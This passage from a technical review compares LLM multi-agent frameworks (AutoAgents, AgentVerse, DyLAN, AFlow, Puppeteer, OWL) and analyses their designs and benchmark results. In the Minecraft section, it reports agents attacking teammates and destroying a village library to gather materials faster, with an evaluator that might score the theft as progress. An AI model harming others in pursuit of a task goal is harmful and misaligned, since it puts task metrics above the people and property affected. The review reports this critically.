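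The prompts may also favour larger teams. Both the Planner and the Agent Observer have instructions not to let one expert do too many tasks, and apart from a rule against duplicates, little in their prompts favours a small team. A single programmer who designs, writes and tests a simple game would probably break the rule against too many tasks, even if the game was just as good.

### What the Planner writes for each agent

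The Planner must specify each agent's prompt, description, toolset and suggestions, written as A = {P, D, T, S}. One of the paper's examples includes a Historical Facts Expert, and the last column below gives a made-up specification for it.

| Element | What it contains | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt (P) | The agent's profile, goal and constraints | You answer questions about history and popular culture; do not guess |
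| Description (D) | More detail about its expertise, which also helps with planning | Knows twentieth-century events, music and television |
| Toolset (T) | Tools selected from a predefined set | Web search |
| Suggestions (S) | Advice on how to carry out the task | Return a numbered list of answers |

These elements define an agent's identity, responsibility and access, and the plan determines when it works. Each agent gets only some of the tools because Chen and colleagues expect that too many would confuse it when it makes decisions.

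Chen and colleagues prompt the Planner to choose suitable experts from a list of existing roles first, and to create new ones only for functions that the list doesn't cover. In August 2023, they also added AgentBank, a collection to which users can add their own agents. Qi and colleagues describe AutoAgents as choosing from a pool of available agents, which is partly right but leaves out the roles that the Planner creates.

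### Carrying out the plan

The Historical Facts Expert belonged to a team that had to write a story about *The Lion King* containing the answers to five trivia questions. One question asked who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival. The plan had four steps:

1. The Historical Facts Expert answers the questions.
2. A Storytelling Expert writes a draft that includes the answers.
3. A Language Expert reviews the draft.
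4. The Language Expert gives the final response.

A fourth managing agent, the Action Observer, runs the plan. It assigns each step to an agent, provides the information that agent needs and decides what comes next. It can add a step missing from the plan, but its prompt then requires it to choose a verifier from the existing experts. The prompt includes no way to create a new expert, so the team has to work without any role the drafting stage missed. AgentVerse, by contrast, can change its team after each round.

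An agent that works on a step alone uses what Chen and colleagues call self-refinement. After each call, the program adds the output to the agent's next prompt as a completed step. The agent continues until it declares its output final or reaches a limit of five repetitions. Despite the name, the agent may do the work in stages rather than criticise and correct a draft. In the Tetris example, the programming expert first outlined the game's logic in pseudocode, then began to write it in Python.

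In collaborative refinement, several agents take turns on the same step, and each sees the others' output as completed work. They stop when they agree or reach the same limit. In the paper's example, a Zootopia Expert and a Historical Expert worked on a story set in the world of the film *Zootopia*. The first described that world and then gave the complete story. The second left out the description and repeated the story word for word, adding no historical knowledge.

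To keep the agents' input within the context window, AutoAgents has three kinds of memory:

- Short-term memory holds the intermediate outputs of the current step.
- Long-term memory holds the results of all finished steps.
- Dynamic memory is a selection from long-term memory that the Action Observer prepares for the next step.

The selection is useful only if the Action Observer can tell what the next agent needs. In a story based on *How to Train Your Dragon*, four historians answered five questions between them, and a Story Weaver combined the results. The Film Historian received only the details in its own question. The Exploration Historian, which had to identify the explorer whose ships included the Niña and the Pinta, also received the answers about tennis, cricket, mountaineering and film. The extra text did no harm here but would matter more on a long task.

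### What does not adapt

The designers wrote the prompts of all four managing agents, and the Planner can only choose from existing tools. According to Chen and colleagues, the public code works only with search tools, although the prompt for the generated agents also includes instructions for writing files. The agents run in an environment adapted from MetaGPT.

The Planner must also include a fifth fixed role, a language expert without tools, and the last step must be that expert's answer to the original question. In the *Lion King* example, the Language Expert approved the draft in the third and fourth steps without changing it, so half of the plan made no difference to the text. A reviewer may be more useful when the draft contains mistakes.

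Chen and colleagues argue that this mixture combines human knowledge of how to build a team with the model's ability to adapt. They also acknowledge that the generated experts differ mainly in their prompts and tools, which does little to make them distinct.

### Results on open questions and trivia stories

Chen and colleagues first tested AutoAgents on the 80 open-ended questions of MT-Bench. Several volunteers and FairEval, an automatic judge that uses a language model with measures to reduce bias, compared AutoAgents' answers with those of single models.

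| Opponent | AutoAgents preferred by the automatic judge | AutoAgents preferred by volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 96.3% | 75% |
| Vicuna-13B, a small open model | 96.3% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 76.3% | 62.5% |

The comparison with GPT-4 is the most informative because AutoAgents also ran on GPT-4. The automatic judge preferred the AutoAgents team on 61 of the 80 questions, and the volunteers preferred it on 50. With so few questions, the volunteers' result is compatible with a true preference rate between about 52% and 73%.

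The judging criteria included level of detail, as in CAMEL's evaluation, and again no single-agent baseline could expand and revise its answer. For a question about vaccination and herd immunity, AutoAgents used expert agents in immunology, public health and language. Its answer was considerably longer than GPT-4's and added an explanation of T cells, but both answers covered the main points.

The second test was Trivia Creative Writing, which scores a story by the share of required answers it contains. AutoAgents scored 82.0% on stories with five questions and 85.3% on stories with ten, compared with 79.9% and 84.7% for SPP. That is about ten more correct answers out of 500 and six more out of 1,000.

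Chen and colleagues appear to have copied the scores for the standard prompt, chain-of-thought and the two versions of SPP from the SPP paper instead of running the methods again. All eight scores are the same to one decimal place. Wang and colleagues averaged a run with an added system message and a run without it to get each score, so a new experiment would be very unlikely to reproduce all eight.

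The model may also have changed between the two experiments. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4-0613. Wang and colleagues give only the version of Microsoft's interface to GPT-4, "2023-3-15-preview", which does not identify the model. They also left out the few stories that triggered the interface's content filter. Each of these differences could shift the scores slightly in either direction.

Even with the same model, repeated runs give different results. When Wang and colleagues ran the five-question stories three times under the same settings, the standard prompt scored between 73.1% and 75.6%, and SPP between 79.8% and 80.8%. AutoAgents' 2.1-point lead over SPP on five questions is larger than the 1-point range across SPP's runs, but its 0.6-point lead on ten questions is not convincing. On the ten-question stories, SPP with the system message scored 85.2%, almost the same as AutoAgents.

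Web search may also have contributed to AutoAgents' lead. SPP relied only on what GPT-4 had learned in training, while AutoAgents can give its experts a search tool. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the experts used it in this test. If they did, the comparison measures access to information as well as roles. *MetaAgent* (2025), a later system that also generates its teams, scored 86% on the task with a search engine and a code interpreter, though it may have used a different model.

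### An ablation with 100 questions

The AutoAgents paper by Chen and colleagues added an ablation after its September 2023 version. The ablation uses the last 20 of the 100 five-question stories, or 100 questions in total, so one percentage point is one question.

| Version or method | 20 stories | All 100 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoAgents | 90.0 | 82.0 |
| Without dynamic memory | 89.0 | – |
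| Without collaborative refinement | 88.0 | – |
| Without self-refinement | 87.0 | – |
| Without the drafting observers | 87.0 | – |
| SPP | 84.4 | 79.9 |
| SPP with persona profiles | 74.0 | 79.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 66.0 | 67.1 |
| Standard prompt | 74.6 | 74.6 |

Removing any one component reduced the number of correct answers by one to three. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that each component matters, but the two versions of SPP show how unreliable such a small sample is. Their scores differed by 0.8 points over all 100 stories but by 10.4 points on the 20 stories, more than three times the largest effect in AutoAgents' ablation.

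The standard prompt's score of 74.6 cannot come from a single run on these 20 stories, because they have 100 questions in total and the score would be a whole number. It matches the average for all 100 stories, so Chen and colleagues probably reused that figure. The 20.6% relative improvement they report for AutoAgents would then compare its score on 20 stories with the standard prompt's score on the full set. SPP's score of 84.4 is not a whole number either, but it would fit 76 correct answers out of 90, so two stories may be missing from that result.

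Taken at face value, the ablation suggests that the observers contribute only part of AutoAgents' advantage, since the system still scored 87% without them, more than SPP. However, every reduced version kept the generated roles, so the ablation does not show how much the roles contribute. A direct test would keep the plan, the memories and the number of calls, but give the agent at each step the same neutral prompt.

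### Better roles or more rounds of work

AutoAgents makes many more model calls per task than SPP, which needs only one. In the algorithm as published, drafting can take 13 calls, one for the first team and plan and four in each of three rounds. A plan with four steps, each done by one agent, can take another 24, because each step uses one call by the Action Observer and up to five by the agent. The maximum for such a plan is therefore 37 calls, although many tasks will need fewer.

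Some of the extra work could help even without expert roles. In the *Lion King* example, the team answered all five questions before starting the story. As with SPP, answering each question separately may matter more than the experts' names.

Results with other models help separate these explanations. In *AgentInit*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the trivia task with DeepSeek-V3, an open model. They largely followed the inference framework of EvoAgent, another system that generates its agents, so their result mainly tests the experts drafted by AutoAgents rather than AutoAgents' execution stage. The GPT-4 scores below come from the earlier papers.

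| Method | GPT-4, 5 questions | GPT-4, 10 questions | DeepSeek-V3, 5 questions | DeepSeek-V3, 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 74.6 | 77.0 | 74.2 | 79.4 |
| One model revising its answer | 73.9 | 76.9 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| SPP | 79.9 | 84.7 | 69.0 | 65.2 |
| AutoAgents | 82.0 | 85.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 |

With DeepSeek-V3, a single model revising its own answer did slightly better than AutoAgents' experts. One round of revision hadn't helped GPT-4 at all, so extra revision alone doesn't explain the original result. AutoAgents' advantage over a direct answer was much smaller with DeepSeek-V3, especially on ten questions, where it fell from 8.3 points to 0.6. SPP did much worse than a direct answer, so neither method's success with GPT-4 transfers reliably to other models. Tian and colleagues suggest that some of these methods may be poorly adapted to open models.

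Tian and colleagues also tested the roles more directly by comparing teams with no roles, teams with roles written in advance, and teams with roles drafted by AutoAgents. They placed each kind of team in the same five communication structures and averaged its scores on six benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. One of the structures was AutoGen, an existing framework that manages the agents' conversation.

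| Structure, with DeepSeek-V3 | No roles | Fixed roles | AutoAgents' roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 91.3 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
| Star, with one agent at the centre | 91.5 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| Layers | 91.5 | 92.2 | 92.8 |
| Every agent linked to every other | 91.5 | 92.3 | 92.8 |
| AutoGen | 90.9 | 92.5 | 92.6 |

Teams with AutoAgents' roles scored 0.5 to 1.7 points higher than teams without roles in all five communication structures. This is some of the clearest evidence that the content of roles can help a team, because each comparison keeps the communication structure the same. But generated roles beat fixed ones in only three of the five structures, and by at most 0.6 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from having suitable roles, whether a person or a model writes them.

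These benchmarks suit fixed roles because the designer knows in advance what kind of problem the team will face, such as school mathematics or short programming. Generated roles had a larger advantage on AIME 2025, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. AutoAgents' roles scored 42.2%, compared with 23.3% for fixed roles, 31.5% for no roles and 36.7% for a single model with chain-of-thought. The gap between generated and fixed roles is substantial, at nearly six problems, but the sample is small.

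The roles brought modest gains for the extra tokens they used. With another open model, Qwen2.5-72B, AutoAgents' team averaged 90.1% on the six benchmarks, while one model with chain-of-thought averaged 89.3%. The team used about eleven times as many tokens, apparently not counting those used to draft it.

AgentInit borrows AutoAgents' planner and observer, so its ablation gives another estimate of how much reviewing the team helps. With Qwen2.5-72B, removing the observer lowered the average score from 91.3% to 90.7%. More rounds of review brought no improvement.

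Choosing among the proposed agents made a bigger difference. Tian and colleagues argue that language models tend to favour their own output, which makes an observer running on the same model bad at removing redundant agents. AgentInit instead converts the descriptions of the agents and the task into lists of numbers and calculates how similar they are. It keeps each team unless another is both more relevant to the task and more diverse, and a model then picks one of the remaining teams. Without this selection, the average fell to 90.2%, so leaving out unnecessary experts may be at least as important as adding missing ones.

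AgentInit also did fairly well when it drafted a team from one sample question and reused it for the whole benchmark, averaging 90.2% compared with 89.2% for a team without roles. Almost half of the benefit of generated roles in this test therefore came from adapting the team to the type of task, which a designer could also do in advance.

None of these experiments gives a single agent the same budget as AutoAgents. *EvoMAS* (2026) makes this comparison for a different team-generating system on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single agent solved 33.6% of the problems using 2.3 million tokens. Running that agent repeatedly until it had used 29 million tokens brought no improvement. Running ten copies and selecting the best result raised the score to 37.8% but used 40 million tokens. EvoMAS solved 42.7% with 29 million tokens.

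Extra attempts with a good selection method thus achieved almost half of EvoMAS's improvement over the single agent, while generating a team achieved a larger improvement with fewer resources. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) also found an advantage for EvoAgent, which generates its agents. It was the only one of six multi-agent workflows with a higher overall accuracy than a single agent with the same model and tools, at 79.7% against 76.7%, and it used 27% more tokens. A debate between agents used 39% more tokens than the single agent but was less accurate. Generated teams can therefore offer benefits beyond those of extra computation, but AutoAgents' own experiments do not establish that its teams do.

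## How AgentVerse and DyLAN change the team during a task

AutoAgents settles its team before the work starts, so it doesn't later add roles that its observers missed. Two other systems from 2023 revise the team during the task, based on its results. In *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023), the agent that recruits the experts receives criticism of the result. DyLAN, introduced in *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), starts with more agents than it needs and keeps those whose answers the others rate highly.

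### AgentVerse's loop

AgentVerse repeats four stages:

1. **Recruit.** A recruiter agent reads the goal and writes a short description of each expert. Each description becomes part of one agent's prompt.
2. **Decide.** The experts agree on an answer or a plan. In the "vertical" structure, one agent proposes a solution and revises it until the reviewers agree or a limit is reached. In the "horizontal" structure, the agents speak in turn and divide the work among themselves.
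3. **Act.** The agents carry out the decision, for example by searching the web or running code.
4. **Evaluate.** An evaluator, either a person or another agent, compares the result with the goal. If something is missing, it writes feedback and the loop returns to the recruiter.

The recruiter generates the roles, but the designers fix the number of experts and how they communicate. The designers used four experts for dialogue, writing and code, two or three for tasks that use tools, and two for mathematics.

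In one example, a user asked for the rules of the Game of 24, a tested program that solves it, and some similar games. An agent called Charlie overlooked the similar games in the first round. The evaluator pointed this out, and the team supplied one in the next round. Reminding the same agents might have worked just as well as forming a new team.

The published prompts suggest that re-recruitment played a smaller part in the experiments than in the design. Only the recruiter's prompt for tool tasks has a place for the evaluator's advice. Its prompts for dialogue, writing, mathematics and code give the task and the number of experts but no feedback, so a poor evaluation could change those teams only by chance.

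### A group against a single agent

Chen and colleagues compared three settings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first is a single model with chain-of-thought prompting. The second, "Solo", runs the whole AgentVerse loop with one agent in the decision stage, and the third, "Group", runs it with several. All scores are percentages.

| Task | GPT-3.5: single | Solo | Group | GPT-4: single | Solo | Group |
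|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 81.6 | 81.1 | 85.1 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| Writing with required words | 76.6 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 95.9 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| School mathematics | 80.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
| Logic puzzles | – | – | – | 59.5 | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| HumanEval | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 89.0 |

The Solo column makes this a better comparison than most from 2023, because it separates the effect of the loop from that of the extra agents. The loop often matters more. In the writing task, a check finds the missing words and passes them to the evaluator, and this raised GPT-3.5's score by 17 points without any team. On HumanEval with GPT-4, the loop added six solved problems out of 164 and the extra agents added three. The evaluator in that test also saw unit test results.

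In mathematics, the group did worse than the solo agent with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, an agent that started with the right answer sometimes gave it up after another agent wrongly criticised it. This accounted for about 10% of the errors. Chen and colleagues did not see this with GPT-4. They kept the mathematics team to two agents because more reviewers made wrong criticism more likely.

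The largest difference was on ten tasks that required several tools. AgentVerse completed nine, while a single agent using ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with tool calls, completed three. In six of its seven failures, the single agent stopped before it had met every requirement. An evaluator that sends unfinished work back should help with this problem, but the test had no Solo setting to measure how much it did.

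The grading was also generous. AgentVerse got credit for a comparison of three cars although its answer gave no driving ranges and stated that it had not found the Tesla's price. Another answer graded as successful states that it provides step-by-step guides to home repairs, but the printed text contains none.

Expert reviewers can also miss flaws. In a case study, the group's calculator program had colours and keyboard input that the solo agent's version lacked. However, it passed the user's input to Python's `eval` function, which can execute arbitrary code, without the restrictions that the solo agent added after its evaluator warned about this risk.

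### Helpful and harmful behaviour in Minecraft

Chen and colleagues also had agents work together in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. They skipped recruitment and described every agent as "an experienced Minecraft player", so the behaviour they observed did not depend on specialised roles.

Some of the agents' behaviour was helpful. When Alice proposed to collect sugar cane while Bob waited, Bob suggested that they both collect it. Agents also handed over materials and offered to help a teammate who was behind. When Charlie began making items the team didn't need, the others criticised this and Charlie returned to the task. The researchers call this conformity. It is useful when the group is right, but in the mathematics test GPT-3.5 lost correct answers through a similar willingness to yield.

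Agents also behaved destructively to get materials faster. They sometimes attacked other agents, and one destroyed a village library. The evaluation stage used only the agents' inventories and their lists of completed and failed subtasks, so it could have counted the stolen materials as progress. The paper gives examples of these behaviours but not their frequency.

### How DyLAN scores its agents

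DyLAN selects its roles from a list. For MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, the candidates were a mathematician, a programmer, a lawyer, a historian, an economist, a psychologist and a doctor. For code, they were six writers and six reviewers. GPT-4 wrote some of the role descriptions, but no model writes a new role after reading the task. Huang and colleagues therefore classify DyLAN as having fixed roles and changing communication, and AgentVerse as the reverse.

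DyLAN first runs a trial with all the candidates:

1. Every agent answers the question.
2. In the next round, each agent reads the previous answers, rates them from 1 to 5 and writes a new answer.
3. At a set point, a separate call to the model, the "ranker", picks the two best answers. Only the agents that wrote them continue.
4. The trial ends when more than two-thirds of the agents in a round agree, or after a maximum number of rounds.
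5. The program calculates an importance score for each agent and keeps the highest-scoring ones, four for MMLU and eight for code.

The selected agents then solve the task by repeating steps 1 to 4. In the experiments, DyLAN chose one team for each MMLU subject, not for each question. Within a single question, only the ranker changes the team.

The importance score works backwards from the last round. For questions with a definite answer, the agents that gave the agreed answer share a contribution of 1 equally, and the others get 0. For earlier rounds, the program first divides each agent's ratings by their sum. If w(t, i, j) is the resulting share that agent j gives to agent i's answer from round t, then

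I(t, i) = the sum over all agents j of I(t + 1, j) × w(t, i, j)

and agent i's importance is the sum of I(t, i) over all rounds. A high rating therefore counts for more when it comes from an agent whose own next answer was highly rated.

Suppose a mathematician, a programmer and a lawyer work for three rounds without the ranker, and give these invented ratings to the mathematician's, programmer's and lawyer's answers, in that order:

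| Rater | Ratings of the round 1 answers | Ratings of the round 2 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 5, 3, 2 | 5, 4, 1 |
| Programmer | 4, 4, 2 | 4, 4, 2 |
| Lawyer | 2, 3, 5 | 1, 4, 5 |

In round 3, the mathematician and the programmer agree and the lawyer does not, so their contributions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Each set of ratings adds up to 10. The mathematician's contribution in round 2 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.45. The programmer's is 0.40 and the lawyer's is 0.15. The mathematician's contribution in round 1 is 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.415.

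| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 0.415 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.365 |
| Programmer | 0.340 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.240 |
| Lawyer | 0.245 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.395 |

If DyLAN keeps two agents, it drops the lawyer. The scores would be the same if the lawyer had been right and the other two wrong, because the calculation doesn't use the correct answer.

### What selection added

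Liu and colleagues tested DyLAN mainly with GPT-3.5. WebShop, in the table below, is a simulated online shop where the reward measures how well a purchase fits the customer's request.

| Test | Single model | Best other team in the comparison | DyLAN, all candidates | DyLAN, selected team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 73.2 | 75.0 (AgentVerse) | 76.2 | 82.9 |
| WebShop reward | 50.6 | 66.0 (BOLAA) | 53.0 | 68.3 |
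| MMLU | 66.4 | 69.3 (debate) | 69.5 | 70.5 |

Selection helped considerably with code and shopping, but added only one point on MMLU. The gain of "up to 25.0%" in the paper's abstract comes from one subject, college mathematics, where accuracy rose from 40% to 65%. The paper used a fifth of MMLU's questions, and these scores are consistent with a sample of 20, so the gain is probably five more correct answers.

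On five subjects where DyLAN did well, the DyLAN paper compared ways of choosing four agents from the seven. Teams chosen at random scored 64.8%, those GPT-4 chose from the role descriptions scored 66.7%, and those chosen by importance score scored 73.6%. The agents' work was thus a better basis for selection than their descriptions. DyLAN calculated the importance scores on the same questions used in the final test, but without the correct answers. When it used only a tenth of the questions for selection, the team still scored 72.2%.

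The selected teams don't look much like teams of experts. The team for college mathematics included an economist and a lawyer as well as a mathematician and a programmer. The doctor's highest score was in high school computer science. On code tasks, selection always kept the agents that had tools, whereas GPT-4 left out both the unit tester and the syntax checker. Part of the improvement on HumanEval therefore probably comes from access to a code interpreter.

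Liu and colleagues dropped the roles for a set of competition mathematics problems, because experts in algebra or geometry had made no significant difference in early tests. Four agents with identical prompts scored 35.7%, compared with 31.6% for a single model.

GPT-4 left less room for improvement, since a single call already scored 88.4% on HumanEval. DyLAN scored 92.1%. Reflexion, a single-agent method that revises its code after feedback, reached 91.4% with fewer than half as many calls as DyLAN, even excluding those in DyLAN's trial stage. AgentVerse scored 89.0%, which is 5.5 points above the single-call baseline in its own paper but only one problem better than the 88.4% call.

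Huang and colleagues later tested both frameworks with open models on ten benchmarks and got mixed results. With Llama-3.3-70B, AgentVerse averaged 61.2% and DyLAN 62.0%, compared with 58.9% for a single model and 61.1% for a single model using chain-of-thought. With Qwen-2.5-72B, AgentVerse averaged 61.2% and DyLAN 61.5%, both below the single model's 62.1%. Smaller models sometimes failed at AgentVerse's recruiting step because they got the format wrong.

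### When the evaluator is wrong

Both systems usually use the same model to produce the work and to judge it. In AgentVerse's mathematics test, the evaluator is prompted to act as an experienced teacher and receives the problem and the proposed solution, but no answer key. If it accepts a wrong answer, the loop ends before the team is revised. It can also reject a right answer, in which case the next round starts with advice about a fault that doesn't exist.

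How much an evaluator helps depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the evaluator accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. If the team keeps making attempts with the same odds until the evaluator accepts one, the chance that the final answer is right is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

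As an invented example, suppose p = 0.8 and a = 0.9. An evaluator that accepts 80% of wrong answers (b = 0.8) raises accuracy only from 80% to about 82%, while one that accepts 20% of them (b = 0.2) raises it to about 95%. An evaluator that runs on the same model as the solver may well miss the same errors, so b is likely to be high unless the evaluator has other evidence, such as test results.

DyLAN has more judges, but they may make the same errors. Liu and colleagues used KL divergence to compare the importance scores with Shapley values, which measure how much an agent's presence improves the team's accuracy on average. A lower divergence means a closer match. When at least one agent's field matched the subject, the importance scores had a divergence of 0.00023, compared with 0.00036 if every agent were scored equally. When no agent's field matched, the importance scores were slightly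 further from the Shapley values than equal scores were, at 0.00035 against 0.00033. Peer ratings seem least informative when the team lacks the right expertise and so most needs to change.

Finding the agent at fault is also hard for later models. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automatic method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were not reliable enough for practical use either. *TeamBench* (2026), which tests teams with separate roles, found that language-model verifiers often fail.

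Chen and colleagues suggest using human evaluators, and models that better resist incorrect feedback. Liu and colleagues propose combining their scores with human annotation. For teams with too few suitable agents, they suggest copying the best ones or adding agents that run on more capable models. Adding such agents addresses the shared blind spots most directly, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

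Later researchers have changed how the ratings work. DyLAN's formula lets an agent rate its own earlier answer, as in the example above, whereas *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) excludes self-ratings from its rankings. *Σ-Mem* (2026) keeps a record of how reliable each agent has been. A central model still judges which answer to trust, but only external feedback updates the record, so the model's mistaken judgement can't count as evidence that an agent is reliable.

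Better information about teammates may still not make a team more accurate. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026), six agents learned whom to consult from rewards based on the correct answers, a signal that neither AgentVerse's evaluator nor DyLAN's raters had. The agents changed whom they consulted, but the experiment detected no gain in accuracy. With 40 questions per run in each condition, it could have missed a small gain.

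## How AFlow, Puppeteer and OWL learn whom to involve

AgentVerse and DyLAN revise a team using the opinions of the same kind of model that does the work. AFlow, Puppeteer and OWL, built since 2024 by the MetaGPT, ChatDev and CAMEL groups respectively, instead improve their organisation using measured results, such as the share of test problems they solve. AFlow searches for a better workflow, Puppeteer trains an orchestrator to pick the next agent, and OWL trains a planner to divide up the task.

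### AFlow's search over workflows

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) represents a workflow as a short Python program that calls a language model one or more times. Its search can rewrite the prompts and the code that connects the calls, but the model and its settings stay the same. The search can also insert ready-made steps called operators. One writes and runs Python code, another reviews and revises an answer, and the ensemble operator picks one answer from several attempts.

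Game-playing programs use Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible moves, spending more trials on the promising ones. In AFlow's version, each point in the tree is a complete workflow and each branch is a change to it. A round has four steps:

1. **Select.** The program picks one of the best workflows so far, or the blank one it started with.
2. **Modify.** A model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments, makes one change. Its prompt lists earlier changes to the same workflow, whether they helped, and some of the workflow's wrong answers.
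3. **Execute.** The new workflow runs five times on a set of validation problems, which are separate from the final test.
4. **Score.** The program averages the results and records whether the change was an improvement.

The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the best workflows stop improving. If there are n candidates, workflow i scored s(i) and the best one scored s(max), the chance of selecting workflow i is

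P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) × exp(α(s(i) − s(max))) / the sum over all j of exp(α(s(j) − s(max))).

The first term gives every candidate some chance, and the second favours high scores.

One search on difficult mathematics problems began with a single call, which scored 48.7%. Round 2 added the operator that runs Python, raising the score to 52.4%, and round 3 added an ensemble, raising it to 52.8%. With λ = 0.2, α = 0.4 and scores in per cent, the chances of these three workflows being selected for the next change would be about 14%, 40% and 45%. The paper's appendix swaps the values of λ and α, which would make the chances more even.

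Round 5 started from round 3's workflow and added a detailed worked solution to the ensemble's options. It scored 55.1%, the best result of the search. Round 8 returned to the plain call and added an ensemble without the Python step, and the score fell to 43.4%.

The differences between good workflows are small compared with the noise. Claude proposed three times, in almost the same words, to add an ensemble to round 2's workflow, and the results were 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%. The code or prompts may have differed, but this 5.6-point range is twice the gain from round 2 to round 5.

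### What AFlow gained and what it cost

Zhang and colleagues ran the search on six benchmarks of question answering, programming and mathematics. With GPT-4o-mini, the resulting workflows averaged 80.3%, compared with 72.8% for a direct answer and 75.1% for SPP. The best baseline was self-consistency, which takes the most common of five answers from the model and averaged 76.0%. The "5.7%" improvement in the paper's abstract is therefore relative and amounts to 4.3 points.

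On MBPP, a direct answer scored 71.8% and AFlow's workflow scored 83.4%. The workflow for this benchmark writes three programs, selects one, runs it on the first of the problem's own test cases and repairs it if it fails. A direct answer can't use that test, so some of the improvement probably comes from running the code, as with MetaGPT.

Workflows from the search were also fairly cheap to run on HumanEval:

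| Model and method | Score | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | 87.0% | $0.022 |
| GPT-4o-mini, self-consistency | 91.6% | $0.179 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AFlow workflow | 94.7% | $0.051 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5, the same workflow | 93.9% | $0.029 |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 93.9% | $0.637 |

DeepSeek-V2.5 with this workflow matched GPT-4o at less than 5% of the cost, excluding the cost of the search that produced the workflow. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a cost of about $44 for one 20-round search on a different task. If a HumanEval search cost the same, a user would have to solve roughly 9,500 problems with DeepSeek instead of GPT-4o to recover that cost.

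### How Puppeteer chooses the next agent

AFlow fixes its workflow before it receives a user's problem. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe Puppeteer, which instead chooses the next agent at every step. Each agent combines a model with a way of reasoning and possibly a tool. One breaks down the task, another criticises the work so far, and others search the web or run code. Puppeteer's orchestrator uses the task and the current results to give each agent a probability of going next. Selecting the "terminator" agent ends the run.

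Dang and colleagues train the orchestrator with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that makes the choices in a run more likely in proportion to the run's reward. At the last step, T, the reward is

R(T) = r − λC(T),

and at each earlier step it is

R(t) = γR(t + 1) − λC(t), where C(t) = F × log(1 + t/φ).

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a grade between 0 and 1 for open-ended work. F depends on how much computation the step used, and φ is the maximum number of steps. In the experiments, λ was 0.1 and γ was 0.99, so each step carries a small penalty and later steps carry a larger one.

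If F is 1 and φ is 4, a correct answer earns a reward of about 0.93 after two steps and 0.79 after four, while a wrong answer after two steps earns −0.06. The reward therefore favours stopping early, but it favours correct answers much more strongly.

The tests covered arithmetic with large numbers (GSM-Hard), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), ChatDev's SRDD software tasks and a writing task. Dang and colleagues ran them with one pool of small models and one of large models. The table gives average scores in per cent. The single model is Llama-3.1, with 8 billion parameters in the small pool and 405 billion in the large one.

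| Method | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Single Llama-3.1 | 42.1 | 57.8 |
| AFlow with Llama-3.1 | 53.6 | 69.0 |
| Puppeteer before training | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| Puppeteer after training | 63.2 | 77.3 |

Training helped a lot with the large models but barely with the mixture of small ones, where scores fell on two of the four tasks. But when every agent in the small pool ran on Llama-3.1-8B, training raised the average from 50.7% to 61.5%. That result is the fairer one to compare with AFlow's 53.6%, because AFlow used the same model.

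Puppeteer's single-model scores look too low. Llama-3.1-405B got 13.5% on GSM-Hard, while *MAS-GPT* (Ye, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports 45.8% for the older and smaller Llama-3-70B by itself. The two papers may have used different prompts or samples, but a gap this large makes Puppeteer's advantage over a single model hard to judge.

In almost every setting, Puppeteer used fewer tokens per task as training went on. With large models it learned to stop sooner, and with small ones it mainly chose agents that used fewer tokens. In one example, a run that had involved two agents shrank to a single agent that kept reasoning. These token counts don't include the compute used for training.

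The agents themselves learn nothing during this process. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the existing pool of agents therefore limits the gains. A newer system, *COLLATOR* (2026), also uses reinforcement learning but has the orchestrator specify the agents' duties, their capacity levels and the dependencies between them.

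### How OWL trains the planner

OWL, by CAMEL's developers, trains the planner in a framework called Workforce. The planner splits a task into subtasks, and a coordinator assigns them to workers with different tools. Suppose a user wants the total of a spreadsheet column converted into euros at last Friday's exchange rate. The planner lists three subtasks: find the total, look up the rate and multiply. The coordinator sends them to workers that can read documents, search the web and run code, respectively.

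Optimized Workforce Learning (OWL) trains this planner by reinforcement learning with feedback from real tasks, and does not change the workers' skills. The idea is that dividing up a task is a general skill, so a designer can add a worker for, say, medical databases without training a new planner.

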